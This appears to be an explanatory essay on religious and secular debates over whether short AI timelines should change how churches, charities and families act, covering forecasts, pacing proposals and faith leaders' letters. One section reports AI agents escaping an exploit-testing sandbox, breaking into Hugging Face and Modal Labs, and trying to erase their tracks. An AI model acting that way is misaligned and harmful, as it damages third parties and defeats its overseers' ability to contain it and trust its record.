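# Religious and secular arguments about whether short AI timelines should change how communities act

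## What AI timelines are and what it means to act on them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Forecasters of nearly every outlook have shortened their timelines since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of the people who now expect enormous changes within a few years conclude that churches, charities, political movements and families should immediately change how they act, for example by dropping slow projects, spending reserves or changing jobs. Others take AI just as seriously but think that planning around an early date leads communities into bad decisions. Both sides include religious and secular people, and much of their disagreement is about questions other than the date.

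### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that AI would qualify if it could take over from humanity should its goals turn out to conflict with ours, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold with planners in mind, because events are likely to disrupt any plan that matures after AI crosses it.

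Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, which is to match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could therefore reach AGI inside a laboratory some time before it put anybody out of work. AGI also has no clear boundary. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks solid from the valley but turns into gradually thickening mist once hikers are in it. He thinks the mist has already begun, and that people can reasonably argue about whether today's AI counts as AGI.

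"Short timelines" here means the belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, writes that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and a long one meant no sign of AGI for thirty years and perhaps none this century. Many people who now firmly believe in long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which would once have counted as a short timeline.

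### How to read a forecast

Strictly speaking, an AI timeline is a set of probabilities, spread over years, for when AI will reach some milestone. The best-known is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. His milestone is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", a demanding definition of AGI.

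A timeline forecast can be drawn as a curve over the years. Its height at each year shows how likely the milestone is to arrive in that year, and the area to the left of a date gives the chance that it has arrived by then. Kokotajlo's curve, as Ord reports it, peaks in 2028, which makes 2028 the single most likely year (the mode), but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median, the year that splits the probability in half, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

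The curve is lopsided because, as with building work, the result can come only a little early but can come years late.

Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential terms, which is a handy way to see what it means for a plan:

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in that term | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
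| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later term | 24% | 100% |

Someone who hears "2030" and plans for 2030 has prepared only for the case in the second row, while the other three rows account for nearly two thirds of the probability.

Naming a single year can also mislead the public. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year, that their medians were somewhat later, and that they did not know exactly when AGI would come. Scott Alexander had already explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing and that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. Many news outlets still reported the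 scenario as a prediction. Ord expects that if 2027 passes uneventfully, people will dismiss the forecasters and perhaps the whole community around them, since most listeners take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, and Kokotajlo's have changed considerably since Ord reported them. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the project reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines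 Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts describe how soon the predicted event could happen if nobody deliberately slows AI development. That condition matters in a year when Anthropic's own chief executive had asked the industry to slow down, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

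METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main cause of the November revision. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material, and according to the report it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the report, taken naively, points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

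METR's investigators saw more than almost any outsider has seen, and they were open about what they could not publish, but everyone else has to take the central estimate largely on trust. Lifland and colleagues concede that even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a fast pace by November at less than 4%, and that they have no firm explanation of why it was wrong. That error is a good reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to be careful with the model's next forecast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

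Other forecasters give very different estimates. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, runs separate questions on an easier and a harder version of general AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled academic AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, sets out the results. Ord's own probability distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Robert Wiblin, summarising an August 2026 interview with Ord, reports that the median had not moved and that Ord could not rule out arrival within nine months.

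| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: a conversation test, exam-style tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
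| Ord, in Wiblin | August 2026 | AI able to take over the world and at least double scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Both AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, but 2042 is for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 is for machines that could do every job. Since jobs consist of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain. The survey team does not know why it is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Quoting 2098 as "what the experts think" would be nearly as justified as quoting 2042. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the sample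 probably under-represents the companies building the most advanced systems, because their staff now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

A forecast can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. The chance of arrival by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%, and the forecaster's overall median is some years after 2050.

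In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This record counts against the late dates given by forecasters who expect slower change, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a person can misjudge next year's test scores and still be right that hospitals, courts and building sites will take decades to change.

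### Three questions inside one argument

People who argue about AI timelines are usually debating three questions that have to be answered separately: when transformative AI will come, how much is at stake, and what a given community can do about it.

Ord observes that the people who talk most about the next few years often think early arrival would matter immensely, even though they do not think it is likely. More conservative voices say that ten or twenty years is likelier, and on Ord's own curve both statements are true. Views of the stakes vary as widely as views of the date. According to Portfolio, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 10% that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, while about a quarter of them said 25% or more. People also use the same words for different outcomes. In an exchange that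 Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI employee complains that some people say "humanity no longer in control" and mean total extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

Communities most often skip the third question. Suppose two members of a church council both accept Kokotajlo's curve exactly as Ord reported it. The church has received a legacy, which it can spend either on a scheme to train new ministers, who will graduate in early 2033, or on a relief fund for members who lose their jobs in the next few years. The curve gives a 63% chance of expert-level AI before the first graduation. One member concludes that the training scheme is a poor choice because it will probably finish too late. The other wants it even more than before. She thinks that a town where half the adults have lost their work will badly need ministers, and that nobody will want a machine at a deathbed. They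 disagree about how valuable ministers will be after AI arrives, and better forecasts of when it will arrive won't settle that.

The example illustrates three terms that planners use. Lead time is the time between starting a project and seeing its effect, here about six years. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. The two council members give very different estimates of the training scheme's leverage if AI comes early. Hedging means giving some effort to a possible outcome without staking everything on it, as the council could do by putting a fifth of the legacy into the relief fund.

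People with different timelines can also reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz and Lifland disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, but both conclude that the world needs more time than it is on course to get.

### The communities that have to decide

A congregation is a local body of worshippers, and a denomination is the wider church or movement to which many congregations belong, often with its own seminaries, schools and pension funds. Religious orders are communities whose members take vows and live under a common rule, and many have lasted for centuries. These bodies are used to planning far ahead, so a seminary, for example, would find it hard to plan around a forecast that shifts by two years in a single autumn.

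The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It is far younger and follows the forecasts closely. Many of its members have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started one of the movement's early organisations, Giving What We Can, in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income over their careers, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

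Advice that suits one of these groups may not suit another, even when both accept the same forecast. Ord thinks governments and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, and that the AI safety community may already be betting on it.

Households also have to decide how to respond to AI timelines. When Ord shared *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that hearing the talk version had probably sped up their thinking on "a key life decision", which they did not specify.

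For all of these groups, the argument is ultimately about which institutions are worth building or maintaining when nobody knows how long the present world will last, and how individuals should prepare as they save, train for work and plan their families.

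## The secular case for acting now

People who are unsure whether transformative AI is near can still argue that a government, a charity or a family should act on AI this year. They need only show that there is a real chance it will arrive early, and explain what kind of harm could follow and how long it takes to build protection against that harm.

### The argument in five steps

1. Transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply.
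2. If it goes badly, people may be unable to undo the harm. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported.
3. The uncertainty will not clear up in time. The pace that METR estimated at Anthropic surprised even Lifland's group, and by the time the evidence satisfies everyone, the acceleration may be well under way.
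4. Safeguards take time to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in June that AI advances at "a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Inspectors need training, treaties need negotiating, and competing companies may need a change in competition law before they can agree to slow down together.
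5. Few people are working on those safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the leading AI companies are all "massively underinvesting" in safety and in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Where few people work on a problem, each extra one should count for more.

So, the argument concludes, anyone able to help should start before the date is known.

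Most of the disagreement is about step 1. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* traces sincere disagreements about AI policy mainly to how fast people expect progress to be. But the argument holds even if there is considerable doubt about the pace. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of early arrival from 50% to 10% still has reason to prepare for it, though no longer a reason to stake everything on it.

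Step 4 is the most important because it links the seriousness of the problem to the need to start now. If a government could put working safeguards in place within a month, it could reasonably wait for a clear warning, even with a 50% chance of AGI next year.

Weakening any of the other steps changes the conclusion. If people can reverse the harm, they can treat AI as they treated cars and improve the rules after each accident. If good evidence will arrive in time, an organisation can write down now which events would make it act, then continue its ordinary work. If thousands of capable people are already building the safeguards, somebody should still act now, but it doesn't follow that a parish council or a nurse should.

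Step 5 is also the step that events in 2026 weakened most. By September, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. These proposals are still far from working safeguards, but the subject no longer lacks attention. Ord's contrast between civil society and the AI safety community suggests that neglect should be judged separately for each task. One more person campaigning for attention may now add little, but someone who knows how to verify a slowdown may add a lot.

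### Why an early date can deserve more than its share of effort

If there is a one-in-four chance that transformative AI comes early, many people who favour acting now would give the early case much more than a quarter of the effort. They would do so because they think early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would be ready for it.

The reasoning is to multiply the chance that a scenario happens by the chance of disaster if it does, and then by the share of that danger that one extra team could remove. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

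| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of disaster in it | 20% | 5% |
| Share of that danger one extra team removes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Overall risk removed, in percentage points | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

Early arrival is a third as likely here, but preparing for it does nearly seven times as much good.

The second row is higher for early arrival because safety researchers would have had less time. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He also thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and he compares studying them to investigating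 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly.

The third row is the weakest. A new team may need three years of training before it is useful, so in a two-year scenario it would achieve nothing. Changing "1 in 100" to "1 in 1,000" makes planning for later arrival the better bet. The comparison depends on what the team can finish in time, which is why estimates of leverage by timeline differ widely.

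### The attack on Hugging Face

For years the case for urgency rested mostly on forecasts and thought experiments. In July 2026 it acquired an incident.

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, as a likely place to find the solutions. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part, and NDTV Profit's *'Godfather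 of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* adds that they tried to erase the record of their actions.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible and had broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually an advocate of fast development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

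Nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about the same behaviour in more capable systems. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That prediction goes well beyond what the incident shows. The attack is strong evidence that a leading company could not contain systems it was already running, which supports step 4. It provides little evidence about when AI will match experts at everything, and since Hugging Face recovered, it does not establish that the harm from a larger attack would be permanent. But it gave politicians who had heard only about hypothetical dangers a real example of AI agents breaking into a company.

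### What each group asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

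The statement asks for the means to slow down, but does not yet ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described it as preparation for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". By September, Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, wrote that more than 1,300 computer scientists had "called for the industry to slow down". Some signers did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

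The statement's careful wording won signatures but also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, called the statement soft-pedalling. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's alarm but thinks the signers were right to limit the statement to what so many senior people would sign.

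In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, lawmakers went further, calling on AI companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They proposed this as a stopgap alongside new laws.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was what he described as drastically faster progress since the summer, driven by AI that helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek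 agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wanted companies to do with the time, including better testing and research into how models work internally.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies modern AI, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit reports that he said this during the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he said it afterwards. The year is how long he thinks governments have to set limits, not a forecast of when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive. For that forecast, he cited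 researchers who now say "only a few years". Governments have less time than that because limits take time to work.

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* reported that the ban would be permanent and that other advanced AI development would stop until federal safety rules existed.

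| Who | Date in 2026 | Request | Would it slow AI straight away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | Government help to develop the means of slowing down | No |
| New York lawmakers | 4 September | A pacing agreement that outsiders can verify | Once companies agreed |
| Amodei | 12 September | Embedded evaluators, then coordinated limits | Yes, without a halt |
| Hinton | 16 September | Safeguards within about a year, and a slowdown | Yes |
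| Sanders and Casar | 23 September | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Yes, by law |

President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". He told reporters that his concern was what would happen if the United States failed to win the race with China.

### What has happened since October

Politicians have moved slowly. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the attack on 30 September. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

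In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still outlining what a law might contain. Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI more generally. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

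The companies have done a little more on their own. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has let some in too. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that neither company gives them the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. METR had the same problem when Anthropic blacked out much of its October assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also published figures showing how its models' ability to predict text has improved over time, and proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone can track the pace.

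None of this has visibly slowed the technology. The same roundup, from late November, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About a fifth of Hinton's year had passed by early December, when Mowshowitz's *AI #197* came out.

### Three demands that people call urgent

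People who say that AI is urgent may want governments and companies to slow the technology down, researchers to speed up safety work, or their own church, charity or family to change how it lives. Each of these demands depends on a claim that the other two don't require, though people often argue as if accepting one meant accepting them all.

Slowing the technology makes sense only if rivals will slow down too, or cannot catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow them closely. On those figures, limits on American companies would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. Readers who expect China to catch up anyway will reject calls for a slowdown, even if they fully agree about the danger.

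Speeding up safety work has no such difficulty, since a company can do it alone. Until the attack on Hugging Face, Mowshowitz opposed forcing companies to slow down, which he thought premature, while wanting them to move staff and money into safety and lay the groundwork for slowing down later.

The case for reorganising one's own community also has to show that the group has something useful to do, and that this matters more than what it already does. The employees, Amodei and Hinton all addressed governments or AI companies. Someone can agree with all of them and write to a senator in support of the Sanders bill without changing their community's activities or their retirement savings.

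Conversely, a trade unionist might want her union to build up a hardship fund at once because she thinks nobody will slow the race. Success with the first demand can even weaken the case for the third. If governments managed to delay expert-level AI by ten years, the church council with the legacy could train its ministers and see the first of them at work before it arrived.

### Warnings from people with products to sell

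Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, so their warnings that it is frighteningly powerful can also serve as advertising. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, while preparing to go public and talking up a $30 trillion market. A slowdown might also suit Anthropic for other reasons. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. The big developers could save billions on training and sell what they already have, while new regulation could hurt their cheaper competitors. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that a slowdown binding China would preserve the American lead.

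These motives are plausible, and Amodei is open about wanting democracies to keep their lead. But the people resisting a slowdown also have interests. Jensen Huang, for example, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Anyone who discounts Amodei's views because of his interests should discount Huang's too.

Some of those raising the alarm have given up jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In September, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of professing deep concern while speeding ahead. Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, on a programme carried by the public television station TPT, thought Coxon's warning drew attention because he was leaving the industry and no longer had a stake in it.

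The employees' statement is a more mixed case. Slower progress could cost their companies sales, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. But many of the signers risked little, because Amodei signed too and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. A rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces has about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signing, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Perhaps Anthropic's staff are more worried, or perhaps they found it easier to sign because Amodei did. Some signers evidently did see a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 are anonymous in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the first day.

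A resignation is good evidence that someone believes what he says, which weakens the theory that the whole alarm is marketing. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up jobs and homes for predictions that failed. The 1,200 signatures are not 1,200 independent judgements, because so many of the signers work in the same few buildings and hear the same news from their colleagues. Insiders deserve some credit on speed, because company leaders had predicted recent progress better than outside experts in Todd's comparison, but nobody has a similar record of predicting the danger.

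Karpf's objection is strongest on who should be in charge. He argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, nobody should leave the industry to regulate itself. Amodei partly agrees in the passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants any federal law to leave states free to go further and injured people free to sue.

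## The religious case for acting now

Karpf doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself, as do many religious leaders. Gerrit Gong told an interfaith council in Istanbul that the small group of people developing AI should not set its moral compass alone (*Faith, Ethics, and Human Dignity in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Gong belongs to the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, a senior leadership body of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

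Religious people who want action soon give three different reasons. Some feel a duty to protect people whom AI is already harming. Some read AI as a sign that the world is nearing its end. Others fear that everyday use of AI is harming people's character, relationships and prayer. The duty to protect and the worry about character give a congregation reason to act this year even if AGI is decades away. Only the end-times reading depends on a prediction, which comes from scripture rather than from AI forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project.

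### Protecting people from harm

Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* article *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" (Kim, 2026). A year earlier, he had acted on the duty to protect by signing a letter to Congress.

The letter came from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders interested in technology policy. Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, and on 23 June 2025 the coalition asked the leaders of both parties to drop it. The 14 signers also objected to a plan to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI. They wanted a strong federal framework that would protect children from predatory online services, stop people using AI to make sexual images of others without consent, and defend workers against opaque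 algorithmic decisions. They also wanted states to remain free to try their own laws.

None of those harms requires AGI. The signers cited no forecast, and their deadline came from the legislative calendar.

The Senate removed the ten-year ban. William Jones (2025) gives the coalition some of the credit in *God, Humanity and AI*, but he also describes heavy pressure from conservative groups and from Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved. A similar proposal came back that autumn, attached to the annual defence bill, and 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress again (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*). Their letter of 24 November had signers from the National Association of Evangelicals, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the Jewish Earth Alliance.

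An earlier letter, to President Trump, mixed present harms with future ones. Two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, sent it on 21 May 2025. Fox News initially counted 18 signatories. The copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is still open for signatures, now lists more than 30, including Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God. The signers asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, so that people of faith and ethicists could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also wanted the country to build tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control."

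Unlike the Logos & Sofia coalition, these signers wrote of danger "especially as we approach artificial general intelligence". A long timeline would make their warning about uncontrollable machines less urgent, but no less correct. They also didn't want the AI revolution to slow down, and they told Trump that America must win the race but shouldn't do whatever it takes to win. These two demands are compatible if America can win with products such as medical tools. If winning requires being the first to build autonomous machines, the signers would have to give up one of the demands, and they do not say which.

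The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, hosted the letter and, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, sent it to journalists. Perrigo took this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The signers may well have reached their views through prayer and study, but the letter shouldn't count as wholly independent confirmation of what the AI safety community was already saying. Moore emphasized who gets to decide. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Business Report (2025), that it is perilous when individuals assume "godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us", an objection that would apply even if those individuals made good decisions.

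Catholic bishops in the United States announced a task force on AI on 16 September, after Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. More than a dozen of them went to Congress that day to ask for safety rules and for laws to protect children online. "Time is of the essence," the chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, said in Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. But Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) noted that he gave no timetable for the task force's work.

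In October the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Tim Higgins that Mint republished. The association had earlier based its interest in AI on the teaching that God made every person in his image, and called for state and federal policies that protect the most vulnerable.

### AI as a sign of the end times

Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the end of the world or the completion of history. Many Christians who expect the end to come suddenly look for signs of it in the news, and some now see AI as one of those signs.

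Higgins encountered this belief at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, where Pastor Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people. Hutchinson opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation, the prophecy that closes the New Testament. "AI wants to be God," he warned. He argued that AI surveillance would be useful to the forces Revelation describes. His congregation had been asking him about AI, and in roughly 50 years of preaching he has never heard such anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

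Hutchinson, a preacher, hopes that AI will find amazing cures, and he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. His urgency is about people's souls. He believes he is ready for the rapture, when Christ will take believers up to heaven, and he worries about those who will be left to face the tribulations, the time of suffering that follows. If God has already settled how history ends, an agreement to pace AI development is irrelevant, and the pastor's job is to get people ready.

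Secular warnings feed this reading. Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people come out "projecting doom and despair", the more others conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. Believers can therefore take Hinton's briefing to Congress as evidence for the rapture. But almost any outcome is compatible with the prophecy, since a rogue attack fits it and a run of medical miracles need not count against it. Higgins does not report Hutchinson naming a date for the end. The Millerites named one in the 1840s, which exposed them to disproof. A preacher who names no year does not have to revise his prediction when a year passes quietly, as a forecaster who named that year would.

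Some people cite the Bible in discussing AI without making a prediction. Gong compared people who treat AI as a god to the builders of the Tower of Babel, who in the Book of Genesis tried to reach heaven by their own efforts. Because the story is about pride, a preacher can apply it to AI companies now without any view about when the world will end.

Other Christians distrust the talk of doom. In September, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reported several Christian scientists' views on the warnings of human extinction. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British group Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that began urging caution when their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt thought extinction "seems overblown", though he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, went furthest and called the inevitability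 of superintelligence a myth, partly because robots need electricity and people do not. This is a weak reason for comfort, because hospitals and water pumps also need electricity, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without robots.

Wyatt belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, a group that wants churches to deal with AI immediately.

### What AI does to the people who use it

Chris Goswami, who founded the partnership, is mainly concerned about what he calls silent adoption. In Christian Today's *We don't want to lose the Holy Spirit*, he said that people use AI because it is available and easy, and that many never ask how it affects them. Churches understood the effects of social media only in hindsight, and he wants them to anticipate those of AI. He doesn't object to a church deciding against AI, as long as it knows why. His group tested its guidelines with ten churches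 from four denominations.

Jace Martinez of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America has given this worry a fuller theology. At a church summit in August 2026, covered by Deseret News, he argued that churches should remain "places of friction", where people face blank pages, ask the same questions again and again, and talk all night. Martinez thinks this kind of effort is how "formation" happens, the Christian term for the slow shaping of a person's character and faith. AI is good at producing a sermon, but struggling to write one changes the preacher. He called this slow work God's "holy inefficiency" and pointed out that Jesus spent three years on it. Before a congregation adopts an AI tool, he wants it to ask what kind of people the tool will turn its members into.

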